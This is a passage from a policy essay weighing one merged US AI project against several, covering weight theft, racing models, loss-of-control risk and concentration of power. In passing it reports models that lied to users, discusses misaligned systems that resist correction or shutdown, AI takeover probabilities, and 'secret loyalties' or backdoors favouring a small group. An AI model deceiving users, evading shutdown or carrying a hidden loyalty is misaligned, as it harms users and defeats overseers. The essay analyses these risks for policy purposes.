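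On the reader's figures, a single project with a 50 per cent chance of losing its weights to a given set of attacks would have to provoke about 1.7 times as many equally good, independent attacks for its risk to reach 70 per cent. A change in the kind of attack could matter more. SL4 protects against the operations that a leading state can carry out every few days, while SL5 also protects against the handful to which it gives top priority. If a merger made stealing American weights one of those priorities, SL4 would no longer be enough.

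The most useful evidence would therefore show whether China is already making its greatest possible effort. If it is, a merger cannot provoke much more, and the commenter is right in practice. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI, a merger could change a great deal. Intelligence agencies may know which is true, but the public does not.

The timing of attacks would also be useful evidence. An increase in serious attempts after the release of better models would support the commenter, while an increase after government announcements, such as the commission's call for a "Manhattan Project", would support Davidson and Hadshar. In 2024, American authorities warned technology start-ups that China and other adversaries had stepped up their efforts to obtain sensitive data, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* story. Those efforts increased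 without a merger, which fits the commenter's view but doesn't show how much further they would have increased with one. Public data could hardly settle the question, since most state intruders remain undetected for years.

The provocation argument applies mainly to China. Another reader objected that better security should discourage China too, because it makes the weights harder to steal. Hadshar agreed, but thought it would discourage China less than other thieves, because China is more competent and wants the weights more. She and Davidson conclude that centralising is more likely to keep weights from other thieves than from China. It is useful to estimate the two risks separately, because a single project could plausibly reduce the risk of theft by others while increasing the risk of theft by China.

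### Whether a government could secure several projects

One reader did not believe that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because overall security would be only as good as that of the weakest project and more people could leak secrets or spy. One of the note's authors replied that what matters is whether every project is secure enough for the risk, not whether several projects come close to the security of one. The author expected that the US government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to two to five projects.

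This seems right about cost. Much of the work, such as writing standards, developing more secure chips and collecting intelligence on attackers, has to be done only once. The companies already cooperate on some of it. For example, the acknowledgements in the SL5 draft include OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head. Guards, secure buildings and background checks cost more as the number of people and sites grows, so a merger that keeps the same staff and sites would not save much on them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without the government, but a government able to vet 1,000 people in one project could presumably vet 200 in each of five. The few specialists with experience defending against foreign intelligence services would probably be the hardest resource to share.

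Competition is a bigger obstacle to better security than cost. In Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at both companies, says that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. A company that accepts these delays alone may fall behind its competitors. The article also reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do a lot more. A rule that applies to all of them removes most of the competitive disadvantage within the United States, although Davidson and Hadshar concede that compliance with strict standards might be hard to audit.

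Companies also have to serve customers, which means running their models on systems connected to the internet. RAND found that securing such systems to SL5 would require more research. A single project could keep its best model on an isolated network and rely on public funding. This advantage would shrink if the project followed Davidson and Hadshar's suggestion and let many private companies fine-tune its models. If it gave copies of the weights to five companies, six organisations would need protection. Letting the companies fine-tune the models on the project's own computers would be safer.

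### Security in December 2026

The leading companies are still far from the higher levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that two people familiar with security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that both were at or just below SL3. Rosen said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

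OpenAI and Anthropic have both been tightening security. Babel reports that by the summer of 2025, OpenAI had moved much of its technology to computers cut off from other networks, restricted which employees could learn about new algorithms and introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms. According to ynet, Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times that defending against state-backed threats required more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models required cooperation between government and industry.

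These ratings affect how much the number of projects matters. The table compares one project with three independent, equally well-defended projects, using three hypothetical probabilities that a determined state steals a given project's weights.

| Chance of theft from each project | One project | Three projects |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% |

The number of projects affects the risk most when security is moderate. If defences are so weak that a state has a 90 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each project, as may be the case at SL3, merging three projects into one lowers the overall risk of theft by only ten points. Reducing the chance to 40 per cent at each of the three lowers the overall risk by 22 points without a merger. Three projects with a 5 per cent chance each are much safer than one with a 40 per cent chance.

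A merger would therefore reduce theft by China mainly if it led to much better security than the companies would otherwise have. That could well happen, since a government that ran the only project would have strong reasons to protect it and would not risk falling behind an American competitor. But the project would take over the companies' buildings, staff and software, so it would start at about SL3. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and a project that reached the threshold before then would have to rely on weaker security.

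## Estimating the risk from racing and loss of control

Developers can lose control of an AI system even if nobody steals it. This happens when the system is misaligned and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Having more projects could increase this risk, both because they would build a larger number of powerful systems, any of which might be misaligned, and because competition may push each project to go faster and take less care.

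### Each project as another chance of failure

Aaron Scher argued for fewer projects in a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's note. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds aligned and misaligned systems. More projects means more draws, so somebody is more likely to draw a misaligned system, even if nobody is racing. Racing raises the risk further, because companies that cut corners add misaligned systems to the urn and the fear of losing makes them draw more often.

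As an illustration, Scher assumed that each project has a 5 per cent risk of building a misaligned system. If five projects' risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them builds such a system would be 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). But companies that train similar models by similar methods may all fail for the same reason. If the projects always succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 5 per cent. Scher thought their outcomes were somewhat independent, which would put the chance between 5 and 23 per cent.

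A single project can also draw many times, since it trains a series of models. Scher wanted such a project to inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and draw again only when confident of the result. A merger makes this possible but does not guarantee that the project will do it.

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that she worried more about one misaligned system with no equals than about misaligned systems in a world that also had powerful aligned ones. Davidson went further, arguing that one responsible project could find and share an alignment method that works for much more capable systems, show experimentally that ordinary training produces power-seeking systems, or develop safety practices that other companies could afford to copy.

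Much of the disagreement comes down to how often an aligned system could stop a misaligned one. Suppose that each project independently builds a misaligned system with probability p, and that an aligned system, if there is one, prevents the catastrophe with probability d. With two projects, the risk is

2p(1 − p)(1 − d) + p²

The left-hand term covers cases where one system is misaligned and the other fails to stop it, and the right-hand term covers cases where both are misaligned. A single project's risk is p, so two projects are as safe as one when d is one half, whatever the value of p. With five projects, each with a 5 per cent risk, d would have to be above 78 per cent for them to be safer than one.

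Davidson preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a 40 per cent chance of solving it. The five are safer if d, the chance that the aligned systems can defend against the misaligned ones, is above 40 per cent. Pessimism about alignment therefore strengthens the case for several projects, as long as aligned systems are reasonably good at defending.

Scher expected that if one group tried to destroy humanity and an equally well-resourced group tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. People are easy to kill, threats against a few of them might be enough to gain control, and technologies such as engineered pandemics seem to favour the attacker. He thought that having an aligned system three months before somebody else built a misaligned one would not help much. The defences he thought would work, such as controlling who may use advanced computers,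 were mostly forms of centralised control.

He gave Davidson's three actions a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk if a project took them. But he doubted that a company would take them, because a solution to alignment would be valuable intellectual property and he had seen companies share little safety research that was useful in products. Davidson answered that a company that kept its method secret could still use its aligned system to gather evidence about everyone else's systems.

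Davidson concluded that one good project would far outweigh one bad one for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and able to design world-ending weapons. In the formula, d falls as capability rises. An analyst might therefore favour several projects when comparing at the Automated Coder milestone but one project when comparing at a superhuman level. Davidson did not say at what level of capability this would change.

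Both men later became more pessimistic about competition. Scher came to doubt that buyers would reward the safer company, because several companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and customers complained but kept using them. Davidson agreed, though he did not expect a government project to do much better by default. He had also become more worried about racing, and thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

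### Gan's model of the takeoff period

The urn argument leaves open how fast each company will go. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models their speed during the takeoff period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Every scenario in the model starts at the first of these capability levels and ends at the second, so the results compare scenarios over the same range of capability.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at a pace given by

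pace = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is a company's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it uses for capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models help with the research.

Safety knowledge, S, grows with calendar time. A company that spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety research adds about 0.086 a month. The hazard, meaning the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, is

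hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of using a model of that capability, and k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A year of safety research cuts both to about 36 per cent of what they would be without it. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

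A company that goes slower reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer there, which adds danger. If the company learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add danger, and no company in the model would do it.

Each company chooses its research share once and keeps to it. It wants to survive, to finish early and to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of the prize against a rival by 2.5. A company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers H by at least

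N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ is the value of a month's head start (0.075) and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (one half). With three companies this comes to 8.3 per cent. For a common rule that sets one research share for everybody and maximises their joint profits, the figure is only 0.25 per cent. A racing company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and it gains by taking the prize from its rivals, which does nothing for the industry as a whole.

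Under the common rule, the companies would take 69 months and face a 5.8 per cent risk of catastrophe, whereas three racing companies would take 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk. The racing figures are inputs, since Gan scaled the hazard to give 75 per cent and chose κ so that three companies would put half their compute into research. The model only estimates how the figures change under other arrangements.

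When N = 1, the formula reduces to r, the same result as under the common rule. A single project without rivals would therefore go as slowly as several companies under that rule.

| Companies | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Risk, danger fixed for the industry | Risk, danger fixed per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | about 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% | about 56% |
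| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 15 months | 81% | about 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% | about 87% |

The research shares and takeoff periods in the table come from Gan's main version, in which the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. In the other version, each company adds a fixed amount of danger. Gan reports that total risk still rises from one company to five in that version, although research shares can fall as companies are added. The estimates marked "about" come from applying Gan's formula for this case and interpolating between the published results.

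Choosing between the two versions raises the urn argument again. If the danger is fixed for the industry, a single project that finished in 18 months would have a 75 per cent risk, the same as three racing companies. The organisation effect would then be zero, and the whole 69-point advantage of having one project would be a timing effect. If the danger is fixed per company, the risk from the same 18-month project would be only 37 per cent, making the organisation effect −38 points and the timing effect −33.

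Most of the benefit in Gan's main version therefore comes from going slowly, which does not require a merger. Several companies under an enforced speed limit would be as safe as one project, and they would still be a decentralised scenario by Davidson's definition.

The 69-month figure is hard to take literally, because computing power that doubles every six months would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time, and the companies would be using less than a thousandth of it for capability research. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, the money the companies would earn from customers in the meantime, and any harm to people outside the companies. Under its assumptions, the danger ends when a company reaches TED-AI.

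### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In the example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 per cent if development proceeds at full speed. That chance could fall to around 40 per cent, with the United States still ahead of China, if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

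Gan assumes that the 40 per cent is the risk after a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder, and uses it to work out how fast safety research reduces danger. The AI Futures Project did not tie the figure to a pause. It put the average risk at roughly 1 per cent a month for each company. Three companies at that rate would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months, which is too short to include an extra year for a pause. If safety research were a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, the risk would be 89 per cent with racing and 7.4 per cent under a common rule. If it were twice as productive, the figures would be 44 and 3.5 per cent.

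The length of the takeoff period makes little difference to the gap. In the table below, Gan keeps the value of a head start fixed and lets the companies choose their speed.

| Takeoff period with half of compute on research | Racing: time taken | Racing: risk | Common rule: time taken | Common rule: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 79% | 65 months | 7.9% |
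| 18 months | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 26 months | 70% | 74 months | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

The gap stays between 62 and 71 points partly because Gan adjusts each case so that companies spending half their compute on research face a 75 per cent risk, however long the takeoff lasts. The table therefore cannot be used to test the common expectation that a short takeoff is more dangerous than a long one.

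The assumed level of danger matters much more. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21. Gan chose 75 and 25 per cent as the ends of a range. Greenblatt has given 75 per cent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, and the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

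Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the risk was below 10 per cent. At that level Gan's calibration no longer works, because companies would put more than half their compute into research even if there were no prize. A merger could then remove at most ten percentage points of risk, which helps explain why they gave more weight to the concentration of power. People who disagree about merging the projects may do so only because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

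### Audits, speed limits and open publication

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is the closest thing the American companies have to a common rule. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI.

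In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits could lead companies to put more effort into safety, but racing would reduce the benefit. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing companies would spend all their remaining compute on capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. With a 25 per cent safety share and a common rule, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. The accord does not require a particular safety share, and Gan does not try to measure how well the audits would work.

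A rule could slow AI development without merging projects. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, with auditors inside the companies to check. That leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research. In Gan's model, if every company uses 5 per cent for capability research, takeoff lasts about 33 months and the risk is 40 per cent, even without the extra safety research. Companies might disguise capability work as safety work, so the group would require them to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. Competitors could then use the research of any company that cheated.

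Gan finds that if every company published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a company win the prize, and each company's research would move the whole industry closer to danger. This only works if companies publish everything immediately, because a delay would give the company that made the finding a head start. Foreign rivals could also read the findings.

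### Other models of racing

Economists and philosophers had modelled AI races before Gan, and they agree most about the effect of the number of competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models teams that each want to finish first and can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams, and more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. According to the abstract, the danger also increases when teams know more about each other, which the three researchers found surprising.

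Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger. Their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas Gan's gives every new company its own computing power. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

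The model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* has a critical number of firms. Below that number, a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. When there are few firms, more resources may improve safety because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety. A merger that pools everyone's chips would then reduce risk by removing competitors and by giving the remaining project more to spend on safety. When there are many firms, more resources per firm increase risk in the model, so combining ten firms into eight might not help.

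They do not conclude that fewer projects are always better. A government project that put safety before speed could make private companies more cautious, even though it would add one more project.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to contradicting the idea that rivals must race. It models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of public institutions, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, and the hazard grows as the leader moves further above it.

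Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances half as fast as a firm can advance. If the hazard of racing is below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down.

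In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, while the companies in Gan's model race into a 75 per cent chance of disaster. One reason for the difference is that Gan's companies choose a research share once and cannot punish a rival for speeding up. Real companies fall between the two models, since they can react to a competitor's release but find it hard to change a data centre they have already built. Fudenberg and Koh's more optimistic result also covers only two firms, and even then a leader whose systems are already far ahead of safety research keeps racing.

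The models also differ on whether information makes racing more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors find that it does, because a team that learns it is behind may cut corners if it cannot respond later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so a firm may hold back because it knows it would be caught pulling ahead. Hidden progress makes this safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. If real companies can also react to each other, outside evaluators such as METR could help several projects to behave more like one. Hidden leads, such as the unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic, would make this difficult.

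### Restraint by one company

One company can slow down without waiting for a merger or a rule, but in Gan's model this reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cut its research share from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent, the other two would cut theirs only to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

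Most of even this gain comes from one company almost stopping, rather than from its rivals' reactions. Each company accounts for a third of the danger in the model, so the risk would have fallen to 61 per cent even if the rivals had not reacted at all. The benefit would be smaller if the dangerous systems came mainly from the companies that kept going.

UChicago News reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues: if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, whether competitors slow down when one company shows a little restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. With five companies, the prize has to be worth more than 15 times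 what each would have anyway, so on these assumptions one company's restraint is less likely to slow the others when there are more of them.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. By Gan's equations, even a company that stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of the takeoff period would finish only about 15 days late, because its computing power would keep growing during the pause. Anthropic's delay should have a smaller effect, since it is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile, because Anthropic also wanted the time to improve its security and might persuade others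 to follow.

### Racing between the United States and China

All of Gan's results so far leave out China. An American project that must stay ahead of a Chinese one cannot take 69 months. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule in the model takes 30 months and carries a 47 per cent risk. This is still much lower than 75 per cent, but foreign competition removes more than half the benefit.

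The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in capability by four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. If China came close, the American companies could speed up again.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that going faster now could reduce racing later by giving the United States a longer lead, which it could use to proceed more cautiously. Interpolating between Gan's results gives an idea of how much the extra time would reduce the risk. A delay of six months lowers the risk from 75 to about 62 per cent, and a delay of 18 months lowers it to about 34 per cent. If a merger lengthened a one-year lead by six months, the risk would fall by about 13 percentage points. If the merger instead provoked China into closing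 half of the one-year lead, the risk would rise by about 15 points. These figures assume that the United States uses its whole lead to go slowly, and they leave out the danger from China's own systems.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess was that a merger would make the race worse. China might centralise its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or try to slow the Americans down. A longer lead helps only if the people in charge know they have it and are willing to give some of it up for safety, which is less likely if they merged the companies to beat China. In Gan's model, a lead would not make an American project any safer if the project went at full speed.

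They also listed reasons they might be wrong. China may lack the chips to go much faster, or the American merger may go surprisingly well. Either would increase the lead and ease the race. And if Chan is right that China is not racing to AGI, an American merger aimed at winning has more potential to start a race than to end one.

Domestic speed limits would use the same lead without sending such a strong signal. The AI Futures Project argues that they would also slow China, because there would be less to copy or steal. American security is still poor, so China might obtain a fast project's superhuman system soon after the project built it. A slower project that used the extra time to protect its weights could have a larger lead when it mattered.

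Other writers question whether winning is worth the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing increases the danger of nuclear instability and leaves too little time for safety research, and that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. It favors international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. In papers collected by Perry World House, experts consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI. One of their alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

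In the discussion under the note, one of its authors thought the case for a joint American and Chinese project was probably stronger than the case for merging the American companies. The US government can regulate a race between its own companies, but not China. But a joint project would lose most of the security advantages of a merger, and another reply said the two governments were really unlikely to agree to work together.

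Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. If each had a single project and could see what the other was doing, both might hold back without a treaty, provided they considered racing dangerous enough. But a national project secure enough to keep its weights from Chinese spies would be much harder for China to observe than five companies that release a new model every few months. Without agreed inspections, better protection against theft could make it harder for either side to trust that the other had slowed down.

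## Estimating how far power is concentrated

A project could keep its weights secure and its systems under control and still give the people who run it far too much power. Comparing scenarios at the same capability works less well for this risk than for theft or misalignment, because the power a system gives a project's leaders depends on how good everyone else's systems are.

### The gap between the leader and its rivals

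Suppose a project has just reached the threshold and needs a year to turn its system into a lasting advantage, for instance by building weapons nobody else can match. If its nearest rival is three months behind, the rival will have an equally good system nine months before the leader finishes, and can use it to prepare defences. If the nearest rival is 24 months behind, the leader finishes with a year to spare. The leader has the same system in both cases, but only the longer lead gives it time to act alone.

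If effective compute grows by a factor of 7 to 21 a year, as estimated earlier, a project with a three-month lead has about twice the effective compute of its rival, and one with a 24-month lead has roughly 50 to 440 times as much. Each month of lead also matters more when progress is speeding up. In Gan's model, when the leader reached TED-AI, a rival on the same path but three months behind would be only halfway there from the Automated Coder, and a rival 24 months behind would not yet have an Automated Coder.

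The expression R(s, c, t) therefore needs another variable, g, for the gap. An analyst can set capability and date equal in both scenarios but should let the gap differ, because a merger changes it. Given the lags of summer 2026, the leading American company would have a rival after about two months, whereas a merged project that reached the same capability six months sooner would have no rival for about ten months.

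### When a lead becomes permanent

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough of a lead, in technology and otherwise, to achieve complete world domination. According to a footnote by Davidson and Hadshar, Davidson tends to mean by the term control of more than 99 per cent of economic output, with the ability to keep it indefinitely.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models how one of two competing blocs could reach such a position by economic means. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which its technology, use of AI and hardware all receive a boost from outside the model. The boost then fades, and the feedbacks drive what follows. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations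 with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The simulations were divided among four lengths of head start and two assumptions about whether investment responds quickly or slowly to productivity.

| Head start | Gap tends to close | 100-fold income gap within 20 years, fast investment | 100-fold income gap within 20 years, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
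| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A 100-fold gap would give the leader just over 99 per cent of the two blocs' combined income, which is close to Davidson's standard. A longer head start makes a gap that large more common, but hardly changes how often the gap tends to close. This is largely because the model's equations are linear, so whether a gap grows or shrinks depends on the strength of the feedbacks rather than the size of the initial lead.

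The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the model's assumptions. The parameter for how strongly a technological lead reinforces itself ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, and positive values mean a self-reinforcing lead, so five-eighths of the simulations assume one from the start. Those simulations produce 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, and it leaves out alliances and loss of control. Its most useful lesson for comparing one project with several is that analysts should record both how long the gap is and whether it is growing.

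Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The toughest policy, which restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases where the technological lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it was. If AI research starts to accelerate itself, limits on a leading project would probably have to be in place before the gap is obvious.

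### Recording access and inspection

Two projects with the same lead can still differ in how much power they hold. If one sells its best system to anyone and the other keeps it for its own staff, the second has a much larger advantage over everyone who isn't a developer. An analyst should record who can use the best system, at what price, and how far behind it the best publicly available system is. Open-weight models help narrow that gap. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes their tendency to catch up within months as the great equaliser "for now".

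A customer who sends questions to a model sees only its answers, but someone looking for a hidden flaw may need the weights, the training data and records of how the project uses the model internally. The analyst should record which outsiders have that access, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether the project can revoke it.

### How a merger concentrates power

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* begins its argument with the loss of competitors. A merged project has more resources than any of the projects it replaces, and fewer constraints. Rival developers have the expertise to recognise misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. They also compete to show that their systems serve customers and society more than they serve the developer.

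A single project would also have less reason to sell access, because it would not face the competition that pushes companies to release better products sooner and charge less for them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculates that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, and links the fall to dynamism at the frontier. A monopoly would also have made some of these savings through better chips and algorithms, so competition does not explain the whole fall. The cost of a complete task may be rising, though, since AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do.

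One reader of the note by Davidson and Hadshar doubted that competition guarantees access to AI models. Suppose it costs $10 million to set up a service, a lone seller would earn $100 million, and two sellers would undercut each other until neither made a profit. Five companies might then all prefer to keep their models to themselves. The reader eventually dismissed this as unlikely, because the first seller has an advantage and companies rarely leave a profitable service unoffered. But the reader maintained that a monopoly would still want to sell its latest system for the money. Whether it did would depend on how much more the system was worth to the monopoly for research and planning than for sale.

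Merging projects could also concentrate power by strengthening ties to government, since officials can work closely with one project more easily than with five. The merged project could gain access to the government's other resources, and the two would become less able to check each other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a private company as the least likely kind of developer to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force and can intervene, a domestic check that a government-run project does not face.

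Lastly, a merger would leave fewer people able to find secret loyalties, which are undetected biases in an AI system towards its developers or some small group. A model might give officials advice that subtly favours that group, or contain a backdoor that its members can use. If the same model wrote the government's software and advised its generals, a few people could use it to seize power. Davidson and Hadshar concede that competition can cause this problem too, because a chief executive in a fierce race would find it easier to justify skipping the checks that might reveal a secret loyalty.

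They treat concentrated power as the main reason to doubt centralisation, partly because they are more confident about how centralisation would affect it. A merger might raise or lower the risks of theft and of racing with China, but it would probably concentrate power, though they cannot say by how much. The harm could also be permanent, because a small group that took over a government during very rapid growth might stay in charge forever. A world with fewer powerful groups would also have less room to try out different values and ways of living. One reader objected that people can wait a few more years for the benefits of AI. The reply was that the concern is the imbalance of power, which could make dictatorship more likely even if it were brief.

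### Objections

Having several projects at the threshold doesn't guarantee that several will remain powerful. If the leader automates its research first, its lead may grow until the others no longer matter. One reader argued that several projects lower this risk only if more than one reaches AGI before any of them becomes very powerful. The winner could also be a company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that laboratories with superintelligence could seize power, and finds no stable balance between AI companies and the American state. The objection that one project could pull ahead is strongest when leads are long or growing fast. If American companies are still two months apart at the threshold, merging them removes a real check if progress is gradual, but very little if two months of progress is enough to dominate.

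A more basic objection is that power over AI matters only if people keep control of AI. Let q be the chance that they lose control, and d the chance of a dictatorship if they don't. The chance of one disaster or the other is

q + (1 − q) × d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger raises d from 5 to 15 per cent. If q, the risk of losing control, is 10 per cent with several projects, their total risk is 14.5 per cent, and a merger would be worse even if it reduced q to zero. If q is 40 per cent with several projects, their total risk is 43 per cent, and a merger would be better if it lowered q below about 33 per cent.

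The calculation treats the two disasters as equally bad. The reader who raised the objection would rather have almost any human group in charge than lose control to AI. One of the note's authors replied that this was not obvious, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

Wide access also has drawbacks. Another reader pointed out that nobody wants to spread other weapons of mass destruction widely for the sake of pluralism. The reply was that governments might restrict particular dangerous technologies without limiting the number of projects or access to safer technologies. Whether this is possible depends on how easily people can separate a system's dangerous abilities from its useful ones, and on whether defences are ready before the weapons are. If AI is capable enough for any customer to design a pandemic, an analyst should count broad access as a danger as well as a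 check on power.

### Limiting a single project

A comment under the note develops the idea of a single project limited to pre-training and safety testing. The project would do only the post-training that those two jobs require, and more than five private companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. Outsiders would monitor the project closely, and it could not charge monopoly prices or use its systems to lobby or shape public opinion.

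The weakness is that the project's permitted work includes building AI agents that do AI research. It would keep the ability most likely to widen its lead, and the companies would have only what it chose to pass on. It could also favour some companies over others or delay a release. A secret loyalty put into a model during pre-training might survive every company's changes to it. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* raises the more general problem that checks on a monopoly depend on policy. A government can repeal a rule, and a very powerful project might ignore it, whereas companies that face competitors have to sell good products to survive.

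Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adding specialised internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks, and a plan for responding to an attempted power grab inside the project. These measures would help against a rogue group of employees, but much less against the project's leaders unless the auditors could report to a body the leaders did not control, such as Congress or a court.

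To limit its power, a leading company, like a monopoly, could be required to sell access to models close to its best at a low price. But when progress is fast, a model close to the best may still be much less capable, and the company could comply while limiting how much computing power each customer gets. It could also withdraw access from opponents, or refuse them particular abilities on safety grounds that nobody outside the company could check. Customers would also depend on a system they could not inspect, and if it had a secret loyalty, cheap access would expose more people to it.

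Selling weights gives rivals more independence. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. At the growth rates used earlier, a tenfold difference equals 9 to 14 months of progress. The rule would not help a rival three months behind, but it would bring one 24 months behind to within about a year of the leader.

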